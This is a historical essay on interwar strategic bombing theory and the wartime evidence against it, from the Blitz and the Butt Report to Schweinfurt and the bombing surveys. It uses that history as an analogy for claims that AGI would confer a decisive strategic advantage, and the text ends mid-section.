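# How wrong beliefs about decisive military technology persist, and what that implies for AI

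## What did the air theorists promise, and what would make a weapon decisive?

Strategic bombing is air attack on an enemy's cities, industry or government, meant to win the war directly rather than by helping armies or navies. The idea took shape during the First World War. Over the next two decades, a handful of officers in Italy, Britain and the United States developed it into a theory. The British and American air services adopted versions of that theory as doctrine, their official teaching on how to fight and win. The boldest of these officers expected a fleet of bombers to end a war within days, almost unaided. Air forces held to the belief well into the Second World War, after much of the early evidence had gone against it.

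Some of the people who build artificial intelligence, or advise governments on it, now hold a similar belief. They expect the first state to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and power large enough to dominate all other states. AGI is AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all such work. The history of the bomber shows how capable and mostly sincere people kept believing in a decisive weapon when its results disappointed them. The belief about AI may still be right, since one mistaken belief about a weapon proves little about another. The question is whether anything similar now protects that belief, or the doubts about it.

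### The stalemate and the way over it

From the end of 1914 until the spring of 1918 the armies in France and Belgium faced each other across lines of trenches that neither side could break through for long. On the first day of the Battle of the Somme, 1 July 1916, the British army lost more than 57,000 men killed, wounded or missing, and gained very little ground.

Giulio Douhet, an Italian artillery officer trained as an engineer, saw a similar deadlock on Italy's front with Austria and explained it with arithmetic. In *The Command of the Air*, Douhet (1921) imagined one soldier in a trench behind barbed wire, and attackers who need a minute to reach him. If everyone carries a musket that fires once a minute, two attackers are enough, because the defender can hit only one of them. With rifles that fire thirty rounds a minute, the attack takes thirty-one men. Better guns had made attacking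 harder, the opposite of what most soldiers believed in 1914, and Douhet expected the next war on land to be worse.

Aircraft could fly over the open ground. Douhet had settled on the outline of his answer before Italy entered the war, according to Meilinger in *The Paths of Heaven*, a history of airpower theory. Billy Mitchell, later the best-known American advocate of air power, came to the idea in the spring of 1917, when he flew over the front in France. In a passage that Mark Clodfelter quotes in the same volume, Mitchell marvelled that an aeroplane could pass in a few minutes over lines where the armies had been "locked in the struggle" for three years.

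The air theorists had little experience of actual bombing to draw on. German airships, and later large aeroplanes, raided Britain from 1915, and the alarm they caused pushed the government to create the Royal Air Force (RAF) as a separate service in April 1918. ACOUP's *Collections*, a historian's blog series, gives the French Farman F.50 of 1918 as an example of the best late-war design, with a range of 260 miles and a bomb load of 704 pounds. But range, speed, ceiling and load were all rising fast, so planners in the 1920s had good reason to expect far better aircraft in the next war. Much of the theory was therefore a forecast about fleets that nobody had yet built, based on a few raids by aircraft known to be poor.

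### The chain of claims

The forecast depended on five claims, each of which needed the ones before it:

1. Bombers cannot be stopped.
2. They will find their targets and hit them.
3. Industrial societies are fragile, so damage in a few places disables the whole.
4. Frightened civilians will force their government to surrender.
5. The war therefore ends quickly, and costs fewer lives than the trenches did.

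Douhet also used arithmetic to argue that interception was impractical. If an air force can strike any one of twenty targets, the defender must station a force equal to the whole attacking fleet beside each of them, and so needs twenty times as many aircraft. This is right if the defender learns of a raid too late to bring aircraft from elsewhere, which was a fair assumption in 1921, when people found bombers by looking and listening for them. Douhet concluded that the only real protection was to destroy the enemy's air force before it could strike.

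Stanley Baldwin made the most famous statement of this claim in a speech on disarmament that closed a House of Commons debate on 10 November 1932. He had twice been prime minister and was then Conservative leader and Lord President of the Council. Airminded (2007), a blog on the history of air warfare, reprints the speech from *The Times*. Baldwin wanted the man in the street to understand that there was "no power on earth that can protect him from being bombed", and added, "The bomber will always get through." He explained that a city's defenders would have to search from ten to hundreds of cubic miles of sky, perhaps full of cloud. The only defence, he said, was offence, which meant killing women and children faster than the enemy did.

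Baldwin meant this as a warning. He thought nations should abolish their air forces if they could, and look for a way to control civil aviation so that airliners could not serve as bombers. He put no faith in a treaty against bombing, because he expected any desperate country to break it. *The Air Threat*, a later edited reprint of the speech, notes that airpower theorists often borrowed his sentence to promote the bomber as a war-winning weapon. In a subsequent debate, described in Airminded's *It's that quote again — II* (2019), neither Baldwin nor the Labour opposition questioned whether the sentence was true. Baldwin used it to argue that Britain needed as many aircraft as its rivals, while Labour used it to argue that such a build-up was futile.

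Douhet thought bombing was a matter of simple geometry. He assumed that 100 kilograms of explosive, incendiary or gas would destroy everything within 25 metres. A circle 500 metres across has a hundred times that area, so destroying it would take 10 tons. The metal casings would add another 10 tons, and ten aircraft carrying two tons each could deliver the total. A country with 1,000 bombers could fly half of them each day and destroy fifty such circles. Accuracy hardly mattered, because he wanted large targets and told crews to spread their bombs evenly.

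Meilinger objects that this calculation allows for no misses, no duds, no overlap and no bad weather, and treats every kind of building alike. Even if every bomb had fallen in the right place, the fleet of 1,000 bombers would have needed about twenty days for London alone, which by Meilinger's estimate covered about a thousand of Douhet's circles. Douhet's own worked example was Treviso, a town that survived 32 attacks by Austro-Hungarian aircraft between April 1916 and October 1918. By his reckoning, they dropped about 75 tons of bombs in total, and he argued that the same weight in a single day would have destroyed the town and most of its people. He may have been right, but nobody had carried out such a raid.

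The belief that societies are fragile was older than the bomber. Biddle (2002), in *Rhetoric and Reality in Air Warfare*, traces it to the years before 1914, when politicians and military planners doubted that urban workers would stand firm in a long war and suspected that an interconnected industrial economy would stop working if a few parts were destroyed. Mets (1998), in *The Air Campaign*, adds that the Russian Revolution and the red scare that followed convinced many leaders that workers were ready to revolt. Biddle finds that airmen analysed the results of First World War raids with little rigour and saw in them the fragility they already expected. Douhet asserted, without giving an example, that an infantry regiment may fight on after losing two-thirds of its men, whereas a factory's workforce scatters once a single machine shop is destroyed.

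For bombing to force a surrender, it has to frighten people, the fear has to turn them against their own government more than against the enemy, and the government has to give way. Airmen had evidence that bombing frightened people. The military writer Basil Liddell Hart, whom Meilinger quotes, remembered people streaming out of Hull at the first alarm to spend winter nights in sodden fields. In the early 1920s, RAF planners calculated from the German raids that each ton of bombs on London would kill 17 people and wound 33. They assumed that half of France's projected air force could drop 100 tons on the first day, 75 on the second and 50 on each day after that, which comes to more than 20,000 casualties in a week. Even that many casualties might not make a government seek peace. Meilinger points out that a dictatorship with a strong police force might not care what its frightened citizens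 wanted.

The scheme was attractive because it promised a quick victory, and the air theorists thought this speed made it humane. Douhet wrote that half the destruction of the World War would have been enough if it had come in three months instead of four years, and a quarter if it had come in eight days. According to ACOUP, by 1928 he was predicting that 300 tons of bombs on civilian centres could end a war in a month. In his last work, a story called "The War of 19—", Germany wins in 36 hours. But Meilinger observes that if nobody can defend and nobody has time to mobilise, whoever strikes first has an enormous advantage, and every crisis becomes a temptation to strike. Douhet drew the lesson for Italy himself, writing that "to be left behind during this period means to be defeated".

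A conclusion that needs all of its premises to be true is less likely than any one of them. Suppose a planner in 1930 thought each of the four claims up to and including the surrender was 80 per cent likely, given that the ones before it held. The chance that all four held would then be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent. In practice a claim can be partly true, and money can make up for some of the shortfalls. An air force that loses a tenth of its aircraft, or misses with half its bombs, can send more aircraft. But sending more will not help if bombed people do not press for peace.

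### Who claimed what

Douhet's theory relied most on breaking civilian morale. He proposed crippling the enemy's air force and then attacking cities, with explosives to demolish them, incendiaries to burn them and poison gas to keep the firemen away. He grew more extreme under criticism. In the 1921 edition of his book he still allowed armies and navies some aircraft of their own, but in the 1927 second edition he called these "worthless, superfluous and harmful", as quoted in Classics of Strategy.

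Hugh Trenchard, who led the RAF through the 1920s, trusted in the "moral effect" of a constant offensive, meaning its effect on morale. He had commanded Britain's Independent Force, the bombers that attacked Germany from eastern France in the last months of the war. In his official despatch, Trenchard (1919) explained that he could either try to destroy industrial centres one at a time or hit as many as his aircraft could reach. He had too few aircraft to destroy any of them, and he estimated that, because of the weather, even a larger force would have needed another four or five years. He therefore spread the attacks so that no town would feel safe. He wrote that the moral effect of bombing stood to the material effect "in a proportion of 20 to 1".

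He gave no measurement behind the ratio, and it is hard to see how fear and broken machinery could be measured in the same unit. He offered it just after admitting that the physical damage was small. The force had dropped 550 tons of bombs in five months, two-fifths of them on enemy airfields, and 109 of its aircraft had gone missing. The Spectator (1919) took the ratio on trust within days, remarking that most Londoners would agree from their own experience.

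Trenchard only partly shared Douhet's views. Meilinger shows that he meant to break morale by attacking factories, railways and docks, and that in 1928 he called the terror bombing of civilians illegitimate while defending attacks that scared munitions workers away from their jobs. Workers who lived beside the factories may have seen little difference. Trenchard was also vague about which targets would work. He said that same year that air forces would attack "the one which at the moment is the best for air attack".

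Mitchell argued for an independent air force commanded by airmen and for paralyzing the enemy's "vital centers", by which he meant cities, factories, raw materials, food and transport. He came to these views slowly. During the war he wrote of the air service that "alone it cannot bring about a decision", and as late as 1921 he wanted 60 per cent of the force to be fighters. Clodfelter gives two reasons why he then turned to the bomber. Aircraft that merely helped the army offered little hope of escaping the slaughter on the ground, and they gave little reason to make the air force independent of the army.

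The US Air Corps Tactical School, where the army taught its air officers in the 1930s, developed a theory of bombing that depended much less on panic. ACOUP describes it under its informal name, industrial web theory. The theory held that an enemy's industry is a web with a few key nodes, and that destroying those nodes would almost halt the supply of fuel, ammunition and weapons until the enemy could no longer field a modern army. This called for precision bombing, which means aiming at a particular installation such as a factory or refinery, by day and with the new Norden bombsight. Douhet's method was closer to area bombing, which means bombing a whole built-up district. The American theory avoided the doubtful assumption that fear would lead to surrender, but it required far better aim and knowledge of which factories the enemy could not do without.

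### Useful, necessary, sufficient

All of these men called air power decisive, or something close to it, but the word can cover very different promises. A weapon is useful if it helps the side that has it, necessary if that side could not have won without it, and sufficient if it settles the outcome alone or nearly alone. Aircraft that spotted for the artillery in 1916 were useful. Trenchard thought control of the air was necessary, since he expected no army to succeed without it, but an army that had it would still have to fight. Douhet thought it was also sufficient, writing that the ability to win command of the air was "necessary—and sufficient" for a nation's defence.

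"Decisive" here means sufficient to win a war alone, so a claim that a weapon is decisive can be proved wrong. Meilinger rejects that definition, arguing that no service is likely to win a modern war alone and that few airmen would say theirs could. He prefers to call a force decisive when it predominates in achieving the goal. But predominance is a matter of degree, and after a victory nearly any service can argue that it predominated. Trenchard's position in 1923 supports Meilinger's view of airmen, since he expected bombing to create conditions in which the army could advance and occupy the enemy's territory. By 1928, however, Trenchard was comparing air attack to a blockade that starves a government into suing for peace, which leaves the army very little to do.

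To show that bombing was decisive in Douhet's sense, we would need evidence that it could have won the war while the armies stood on the defensive. It is not enough that the winning side had bombers, or even that it would have lost without them. Douhet needed the stronger claim because he was asking Italy to shrink its army and navy year by year and give the money to the air force. Bombers that were merely useful, or even indispensable, would not have justified that request.

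## What evidence against the bomber had appeared by the end of 1943?

Before 1939 no air force had bombed an industrial country in the way that Douhet or Trenchard proposed, so people had to predict the results from a few raids in the First World War. By the end of 1943, the Second World War had provided better evidence on each claim in the air theorists' forecast. This section begins with London because the British government had estimated in advance how many people German bombs would kill.

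### Fifty casualties per ton

The estimate multiplied the tons of bombs that officials expected by the casualties they expected from each ton. Titmuss (1950) reconstructs the origin of the figure for casualties per ton in *The Expected Consequences*, a chapter of the official history of Britain's wartime social services. In 1924 the Air Staff, the officers who planned for the RAF, based it on the sixteen night raids that German aeroplanes had made on London in 1917 and 1918. Those raids killed 270 people and injured 818, and the Air Staff put the weight of bombs at 21 tons. That is about 52 casualties per ton, which they rounded to 50.

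Titmuss finds many faults in this figure. The official history of the air war later raised the tonnage to about 24.5. The casualties included 130 from British anti-aircraft shells and 28 from a rush to a shelter in the East End. Excluding those casualties and using the corrected tonnage lowers the ratio to 38. Even this ratio depended heavily on chance, since two raids by seventeen aircraft caused more than 40 per cent of the casualties, and the disaster at one printing works caused 123 of them.

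Officials could have picked other ratios. According to *The Expected Attack*, the preceding chapter of the same history, German bombs had caused 16 casualties per ton across Britain as a whole, but 121 per ton in the two daylight raids on London. The raid of 13 June 1917 contributed most to the daylight figure. Twenty German bombers killed 162 people and injured 432 that day, according to *Air raid casualties in the First World War* (2015). Fifty casualties per ton was therefore a defensible guess for a crowded city caught by surprise, but a poor ratio to apply to every raid, because people leave a city under attack or learn to take shelter. Titmuss points out that each raid would also reduce the population exposed to the next one.

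The Air Staff meanwhile kept raising its estimate of the tonnage Germany could drop. In 1934 it thought the German air force might drop 150 tons a day. By 1937 it thought the Germans could drop 644 tons a day, and perhaps 3,500 on the first day. That year a committee on compensation for civilians assumed that the attack would last sixty days and estimated that it would kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. At fifty casualties per ton, 1.8 million casualties implies 600 tons a day, close to the Air Staff's figure. With deaths on this scale, coffins would have needed 20 million square feet of timber a month, so the Home Office expected to bury the dead in mass graves or burn them in lime. In April 1939 the Ministry of Health sent local authorities a million burial forms.

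By then few senior officials in the civil departments knew where the multiplier for casualties per ton of bombs had come from. The Spanish Civil War gave them a chance to check it. Reports from Barcelona in March 1938 put the casualties from 42 tons of bombs at 3,000, or about 72 per ton, and the Air Raid Precautions Department adopted that higher figure. About six months later the Home Office received totals for nearly the whole war in Barcelona, which came to 17 casualties per ton. Titmuss could not tell from the files whether all the planners concerned ever saw these totals.

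The German air force began its sustained bombing of London, the Blitz, in September 1940. In September and October it killed about 13,000 civilians across Britain, so the forecast for sixty days had been too high by a factor of about 45. By the time the Blitz ended in May 1941 it had killed about 43,000. Most of the error lay in the multiplier. Roughly 18,000 tons of high explosive killed roughly 20,000 Londoners, little more than one person per ton, where the official figure implied seventeen. The exaggerated tonnage accounts for the rest, a factor of about three. In October 1941 Winston Churchill, the prime minister, reminded the Chief of the Air Staff, Sir Charles Portal, that Britain had provided 750,000 hospital beds for air-raid casualties and had never needed more than 6,000. (His memoirs print the first number as 250,000.)

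Titmuss defends the planners, whose duty was to prepare for the worst. Providing too many hospital beds is a smaller mistake than providing too few. But the planners came to treat a worst-case estimate as a description of what bombs do. Anyone who checked the calculation in 1939 could have seen that most of the known errors made the estimate too high. By the summer of 1941, the bombing of London had provided direct evidence. If a ton of bombs killed about one person there, British airmen had little reason to expect it to kill many more in Berlin.

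### Panic and the Blitz

Forecasts of panic relied on even thinner evidence. In the winter of 1917–18 more than 100,000 Londoners a night sheltered in underground stations, and on one night in February about 300,000 did. In 1924 the government's first committee on air-raid precautions concluded, largely from such reports, that the effect of bombing on morale would far exceed the physical damage. Titmuss asks whether the crowds in the stations showed panic at all, when the authorities had hardly thought about shelters or evacuation. They may simply have been taking sensible cover from the bombs.

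Psychiatrists shared the officials' fears. In 1938 a committee of London psychiatrists suggested that psychiatric casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. On the government's forecasts, that meant three or four million psychiatric cases in six months. In May 1939, however, Barcelona's professor of psychiatry told the Ministry of Health that he had seen no marked increase in acute mental illness during the Spanish Civil War.

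Evidence from the Blitz supported the professor's view. Psychiatrists' consulting rooms were deserted once the bombing began, according to The Spectator's (1950) review of Titmuss's history, and officials had to coax people into leaving the cities. In *The special problem created by intensive night bombing at Portsmouth, Southampton*, Chatfield (1941) found that fewer people were leaving the two ports at night than earlier estimates had suggested. He rejected the claim that morale there was low, but expected the numbers leaving to rise if the raids became serious again.

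The bombing may still have frightened people, but the theory depended on that fear turning them against their own government. After eight months of raids, the British government was no nearer to asking for terms, even though London alone had taken about sixty times the 300 tons of bombs that Douhet had thought enough to end a war.

British industry also recovered faster than the theory of a fragile economy implied. After the raid on Coventry on 14 November 1940, Air Ministry analysts estimated that the city's activity fell by 63 per cent and took 35 days to return to normal. War History Online's *Revealing the Ineffectiveness of Early British Night-Bombing Raids* quotes A. V. Hill, a scientist and member of parliament, who told the House of Commons that Britain had lost about as much production in the worst month of the Blitz as it did over the Easter holidays.

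By mid-1941, German bombing had failed to break Britain. Advocates of bombing could fairly reply that the scale was too small. London received about 70 tons a night on average over the eight months, a tenth of what the Air Ministry had predicted in 1939, and nobody knew what ten times as much would do. Still, the bombing was the best evidence available about how civilians behave. A wartime report on public opinion in MOI Digital's *A History of the Ministry of Information, 1939-46* recorded people asking why bombing should "break German morale when it stiffened ours".

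### Exercises, radar and the first daylight raids

British airmen had overestimated German bombers, and well before the war they also had evidence that their own bombers could not do what the plans required. The British official history, *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945* (Webster and Frankland, 1961), describes a force that had trouble finding its way around England. Over two years in the late 1930s, Bomber Command pilots made 478 forced landings because they were lost. In May 1939 one of its group commanders reported that a crew flying by day above cloud, and calculating its position from speed, course and wind, could expect to get only within about fifty miles of its target.

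Night flying was harder and crews practised it little. In 1938 only one flying hour in eleven was at night, and few of those hours were in real darkness. The Air Ministry's Bombing Committee first discussed night bombing in detail in April 1937, nineteen years after the RAF was created. Air Commodore Arthur Harris, who later led Bomber Command, tested flares in the Middle East and concluded that they could not light a small target well enough for a crew to recognise it from high altitude.

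Some squadrons bombed accurately in training, but in daylight and good weather, and often from heights at which real defences would have shot them down. Sir Edgar Ludlow-Hewitt, who commanded the bombers from 1937, told a committee in March 1938 that such results bore no relation to bombing in war. He also agreed that high-level bombing could not destroy a precise target quickly or economically. When the RAF bombed an aerodrome on Salisbury Plain, with aircraft and vehicles spread out around it, the damage was almost negligible. This counted against Douhet's plan, which began with destroying the enemy's air force on the ground.

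The Air Staff had these results before the war and partly accepted them. It wanted to limit the bombing for as long as possible while the force grew. The exercises showed that Bomber Command could not yet find and hit its targets. They could not show whether better equipment would fix this, and the RAF made that harder to learn by failing to set up a bombing trials unit until 1940.

Radar was evidence against another claim, that nobody could stop the bomber. In arguing against defence, Douhet had assumed that warning would come too late to move fighters between targets. In February 1935 British scientists showed that they could locate an aircraft by the radio waves it reflected, and by 1939 a chain of stations could detect raids while they were still over the sea. A controller could then send the same squadrons to meet an attack wherever it was heading. The hundreds of cubic miles of cloudy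 sky that Baldwin had described were much less of an obstacle once the defenders knew roughly where to look.

The German air force withdrew its dive-bombers after 18 August 1940, apparently because the fighter defences had "proved too good for the enemy", as Keith Park wrote in *German Air Attacks on England 8 Aug-10 Sep 1940*. Park commanded the fighters defending south-east England and had an interest in saying so, but by October the Germans were doing most of their bombing at night, when bombers still got through. A Fighter Command despatch, printed in the London Gazette in 1948, explains that night fighters' radar had a range of at most three and a half miles, and less at low altitude, so controllers on the ground had to guide the fighter to within about three miles of the bomber.

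If radar and fast fighters could defend Britain by day, they could also defend Germany. Webster and Frankland observe that this was an urgent problem for Bomber Command, whose main plan in 1939 was a daylight attack on the Ruhr, Germany's chief industrial region. German engineers had demonstrated a radar with a range of 90 kilometres in July 1938. The British held that bombers in tight formation could protect one another with their guns, but Ludlow-Hewitt warned in July 1939 that the gunners had no real confidence in their ability to use them.

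The first attack, on German warships on 4 September 1939, involved 29 aircraft, of which ten returned without finding a target and seven were lost. On 3 December, 24 Wellington bombers met German fighters near Heligoland and all returned safely, which seemed to support the theory that bombers in formation could defend themselves. On 14 December, six of twelve bombers were destroyed or crashed on landing, but the weather was bad and anti-aircraft fire could have caused the losses. The evidence was much harder to dispute four days later, when twelve of the 22 Wellingtons that reached the German coast were lost in clear skies, most of them to German fighters.

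These were small operations, and one of them had gone well. But Webster and Frankland rank the three December actions among the most important of the war for their effect on later operations, and by the spring of 1940 Bomber Command had switched to night operations. Its crews already knew some of the difficulties of flying at night. War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* describes how aircraft dropping leaflets over Germany in the first months of the war strayed over neutral Denmark, the Netherlands and Belgium, and sometimes crash-landed there.

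### The Butt Report

For the next year Bomber Command judged its raids mainly by what returning crews reported. Sir Richard Peirse, who took over the command in October 1940, doubted these reports. He estimated that month that one aircraft in three attacked its main target on shorter flights, and one in five on longer ones. Cameras could show whether aircraft had reached their targets, but in December 1940 the command had only thirteen that worked at night. *Bomber Command in Crisis, 1941–42 Part I* (2015) reports that the command had 75 by March 1941 and 200 by that September.

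In the summer of 1941, Churchill's scientific adviser, the physicist Frederick Lindemann (Lord Cherwell), asked David Bensusan-Butt, a young economist on his staff, to compare photographs taken during bombing raids with the crews' claims. Butt finished his report on 18 August. He had examined 633 photographs (rounded to 650 in the report) from about a hundred raids between 2 June and 25 July. For each photograph, a crew member had dropped a bright flash through the aircraft's flare chute while the camera recorded the ground below. Butt compared the place shown with where the crew believed they had been, and used the records of each operation to see which aircraft had reported an attack.

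Butt counted an aircraft as successful if it came within five miles of its target. This was a generous test, because a circle of that radius covers more than 75 square miles, and around any German town except Berlin, most of that area was open country. The circle is also about 100,000 times as large as the area that Douhet had expected 100 kilograms of explosive to destroy. The results below cover only aircraft recorded as having attacked their targets.

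| Target or conditions | Share that came within five miles |
|---|---|
| All targets | One in three |
| French ports | Two in three |
| Germany as a whole | One in four |
| The Ruhr | One in ten |
| Full moon | Two in five |
| New moon | One in fifteen |

The French ports were easier to find because they were close and a coastline is easy to recognise at night. The Ruhr was further away, and haze and heavy anti-aircraft fire made it hard to see. Its factories were also the most important to a plan for crippling German industry.

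Many of the aircraft that set out never reported an attack, because they turned back, failed to find the target or were shot down. Butt wrote that less than one-third of all sorties reached the five-mile circle, and later accounts disagree about how much less. Webster and Frankland explain that counting every aircraft sent out reduces the proportions by another third. That reduces one-third to two-ninths, or about 22 per cent, which agrees with the figure of one in five in *Bomber Command in Crisis*. War History Online also gives "one in five", but wrongly applies it to the crews who said they had bombed instead of to all aircraft sent out. Some accounts put the share of all aircraft as low as 5 per cent. That cannot be right for the whole sample, though it is roughly what the same reduction gives for the Ruhr (7 per cent) or for moonless nights (4 per cent).

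Senior officers at Bomber Command raised reasonable doubts about Butt's method. The weather in June and July had been unusually bad, and the photographs covered only a tenth of the sorties. Butt acknowledged that crews had taken nearly half of the photographs at a moment other than bomb release, and that a banking aircraft or a late flash could make a photograph misleading. Air Vice-Marshal Robert Saundby suggested that squadron commanders gave the cameras to the crews they trusted least. Harris later said that they gave them to their best crews, in which case the true results were worse than the photographs showed.

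A second study largely answered these objections. Bomber Command's Operational Research Section, a new group of scientists, reviewed bombing in the three months after the report and found that only 15 per cent of aircraft had bombed within five miles of the target. On the night of 1 October 1941, the command set out to bomb Karlsruhe and Stuttgart, and observers reported its aircraft over 27 other places, including Chemnitz, more than 200 miles from Stuttgart. The RAF's tracking of German raids suggested that the Germans had similar trouble, with only 24 per cent of their bombers reaching the target area.

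Butt had measured navigation, and his figures showed that crews could not bomb factories precisely at night with the equipment of 1941. The figures did not directly show whether bombing would work if crews could find their targets, and radio aids to navigation were already on the way. But the report undermined nearly every earlier estimate of damage, since those estimates assumed that the bombs had fallen roughly where the crews said. The Air Staff responded by making whole towns the target. German night defences were also improving. On 7 November 1941 Bomber Command sent 169 aircraft to Berlin and lost 21, or 12 per cent, and within a week it received orders to conserve its strength.

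### Hamburg and Schweinfurt

Some of the evidence from 1943 favoured the bomber. In late July, the RAF killed some 37,000 people in Hamburg in raids over about a week, most of them in a single night when fires merged into a firestorm. About a million people fled. The bombers had confused German radar by dropping strips of metal foil, and warm, dry weather helped the fires spread. The effect of the raids was close to what Douhet had described, and it alarmed the German leadership. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, warned Hitler that six more such attacks could halt arms production.

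No other German city suffered on that scale in 1943. Hamburg showed that bombers could wreck a great city in a week, which many sceptics would have doubted after reading the Butt Report. But its survivors did not rise against their government, and the government did not seek peace. Because Germany was a police state, it was unclear whether people had kept their nerve or had no way to act on their fear. The distinction made little difference to the theory, since either would prevent the surrender that bombing was meant to produce.

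The Americans were testing the other version of the theory. They believed that heavily armed B-17 bombers, flying in close formation by day, could fight their way to a chosen factory without escort. British experience with the Wellington in 1939 counted against this, but the B-17 carried more and heavier guns and flew higher. Few airmen saw an alternative to flying without escort. Portal had told Churchill in June 1941 that a fighter with the range to accompany bombers would always be inferior to the short-range fighters it met.

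Schweinfurt, a town in northern Bavaria, made roughly half of Germany's ball bearings, which nearly every engine and vehicle needs. It was the kind of target that planners who followed the industrial web theory looked for. On 17 August 1943 the US Eighth Air Force sent 376 B-17s to Schweinfurt and to an aircraft factory at Regensburg. The escorting fighters ran short of fuel and turned back near the German border, and 60 bombers, 16 per cent of the force, did not return. On 14 October the Eighth sent 291 bombers to Schweinfurt and lost another 60, or 21 per cent. Seventeen more came back damaged beyond repair.

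An American airman had to complete 25 missions before going home. If a force loses 5 per cent of its aircraft on each mission, his chance of surviving all 25 is 0.95 to the power of 25, or about 28 per cent. If it loses 20 per cent, his chance is less than half of one per cent. No air force could train crews fast enough to replace losses at that rate, and the Eighth Air Force stopped sending unescorted bombers deep into Germany.

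Both raids damaged the ball-bearing works, the second severely. But the theory required the attackers to destroy such a target and keep it out of action, and the Americans could not return until February 1944, which gave the Germans four months to repair machines, draw on stocks and move production elsewhere. The raids therefore left open whether losing its ball bearings would have crippled German industry. They gave much clearer evidence that bombers could not protect themselves, since large formations of the best-armed bombers in service had suffered the losses both times. Webster and Frankland call the long-range fighter the Americans' "prime necessity", and think the Americans acquired the one they needed, the Mustang, almost by accident. It flew its first escort missions in December 1943, so by the end of the year no one could yet know what bombers could do with fighters escorting them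 all the way to the target.

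## Was the belief wrong, or only early?

At the end of 1943, a defender of strategic bombing could fairly say that nobody had yet tried it on the scale the theory required. The Allies dropped 150,700 tons of bombs on Germany in all of that year, and 481,400 tons in the second half of 1944.

The defenders add that airmen seldom got to fight the campaign they wanted. Allied planners expected an invasion to decide the war, and the bombers based in England spent the spring and early summer of 1944 preparing for it. Biddle, in a later study for the Strategic Studies Institute, part of the US Army War College, accepts that air forces are rarely free to bomb as they prefer. On the defenders' view, the first proper trial began in mid-1944 and lasted less than a year.

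### What the surveys found in Germany

The American government sent the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, which had posts for 300 civilians and 850 servicemen, to judge the results. Its staff followed the armies into Germany, questioned thousands of people and searched for records. The survey concluded that "Allied air power was decisive in the war in Western Europe" (summary reports of 1945 and 1946, reprinted by Air University Press in 1987).

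That verdict covers everything aircraft did, including sinking submarines and supporting armies, so it does not mean that bombing Germany could have won the war by itself. Historians also dispute how independent the survey was of the air forces. A guide to sources from the US Army Heritage and Education Center warns that the detailed reports do not always support the claims in the summary volumes. The findings on particular targets are more useful than the overall verdict.

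Bombing frightened Germans and turned many of them against their leaders. The survey found that people had lost faith in victory and in the government, and would have voted to leave the war well before the surrender if they could have. In 1944 the police arrested one German in every thousand for a political offence. But most workers kept going to work, and the government fought on after bombing had killed at least 305,000 people and left 7.5 million homeless. The air theorists were right that bombing would cause fear and partly right that it would cause anger, but wrong to think that either would make a police state give in.

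The raids on cities had little effect on arms production before the autumn of 1944. In ten cities that the survey studied closely, output fell after a raid and largely recovered within a few weeks, partly because most factories stood on the outskirts. Chrimicles's *The Paradox of Precision* uses the survey's detailed reports to show that Hamburg regained 80 per cent of its productive capacity within five months of the firestorm. Germany also had spare factory capacity and labour. Most arms factories ran a single shift, and the country still had 1.3 million domestic servants when Britain had cut its number to half a million.

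The same slack reduced the effect of attacks on selected factories. At Schweinfurt, ball-bearing output fell to 35 per cent of its earlier level in September 1943, but the Germans had stocks and redesigned equipment to use other bearings. The survey found no evidence that these attacks measurably affected essential war production. In late February 1944, American bombers dropped 3,636 tons on aircraft plants in a week, but the German air force accepted more aircraft in March than in January.

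Yet that campaign helped to destroy the German air force, in a way the early theorists had not foreseen. The Mustang fighters that now escorted the bombers had orders to seek out German fighters instead of staying close to the formation. German pilots had to come up to defend the factories, and the Americans claimed more than 1,100 of their aircraft in each of the first three months of 1944. Germany could replace the aircraft but not the experienced pilots. Its air generals later said they had only 80 operational aircraft in France to oppose the D-Day landings. Douhet had expected bombers to win command of the air by destroying aircraft on the ground, but fighters won most of it by shooting down the planes that came up to stop the bombers.

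Command of the air let the Allies hit the same targets repeatedly, which is how they finally cut off Germany's oil. Synthetic plants, which made fuel from coal, were Germany's main source of oil and its only source of aviation gasoline. Their output fell from 316,000 tons a month before the attacks began in May 1944 to 17,000 tons in September. The largest plant, Leuna, was back in partial operation about ten days after the first raid. The Allies attacked it 22 times over the following year, with 6,552 bomber sorties and 18,328 tons of bombs, and held its average output to 9 per cent of capacity.

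The damage spread much as the industrial web theory had predicted. The oil plants also supplied ingredients for explosives and rubber, so by the end of the war the Germans were padding out their shells with rock salt. The air force cut back pilot training for lack of fuel. In early 1945 the German army massed 1,200 tanks on the Vistula to stop the Russians, but the tanks had no gasoline, so the Russians overran them.

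The survey gave even more weight to the attacks on railways and canals, which it called the decisive blow to the German economy. The railways loaded about 900,000 freight cars in a week in August 1944, 550,000 in the week before Christmas and 214,000 in the first week of March. Most German industry ran on coal, and coal could no longer leave the Ruhr.

Churchill allowed only a modest British survey. In its *Report on the effects of strategic air attacks on German towns* (1946), the British Bombing Survey Unit concluded that the RAF's area bombing had failed to break morale and had done little to reduce German war production until late in the war. Like the American survey, it attributed Germany's economic collapse mainly to the attacks on transport. The unit's scientific director, the zoologist Solly Zuckerman, had pressed for attacks on railways before the invasion, so he was judging his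 own advice, though the American survey's agreement makes that less of a worry.

A believer in the industrial web could claim that better targets would have brought results sooner. The American planners had not targeted electric power because they thought Germany could switch current between regions. The survey found that they were wrong, that the system was already short of capacity, and that the loss of 45 large power stations would have removed almost 40 per cent of that capacity. But to apply the theory, planners had to know which parts of an enemy's economy were indispensable, and the survey judged American information on the German economy at the start of the war to be inadequate.

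The bombing was also inaccurate. Only about 20 per cent of the bombs Americans aimed at precision targets fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point, although the figure reached 70 per cent in February 1945.

It is unclear whether bombing could have done all of this without armies. Germany ran short of fuel partly because it was fighting on two fronts and because the Soviet army captured the Romanian oilfields in August 1944. The survey judged that, as of early 1945, the German armies would have had to stop any effective fighting within a few months even if nobody had invaded Germany itself. This is the best evidence from the European war that bombing could be decisive, but by then the German army had lost millions of men, most of them to the Soviet Union.

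### Did bombing achieve more than the surveys saw?

German arms output rose for most of the war, but this doesn't prove that bombing failed, because the proper comparison is with what Germany would have produced without the bombing. Critics have often cited the rise as proof of failure, an argument that Meilinger (2003), in *Airpower*, lists among the myths about strategic bombing.

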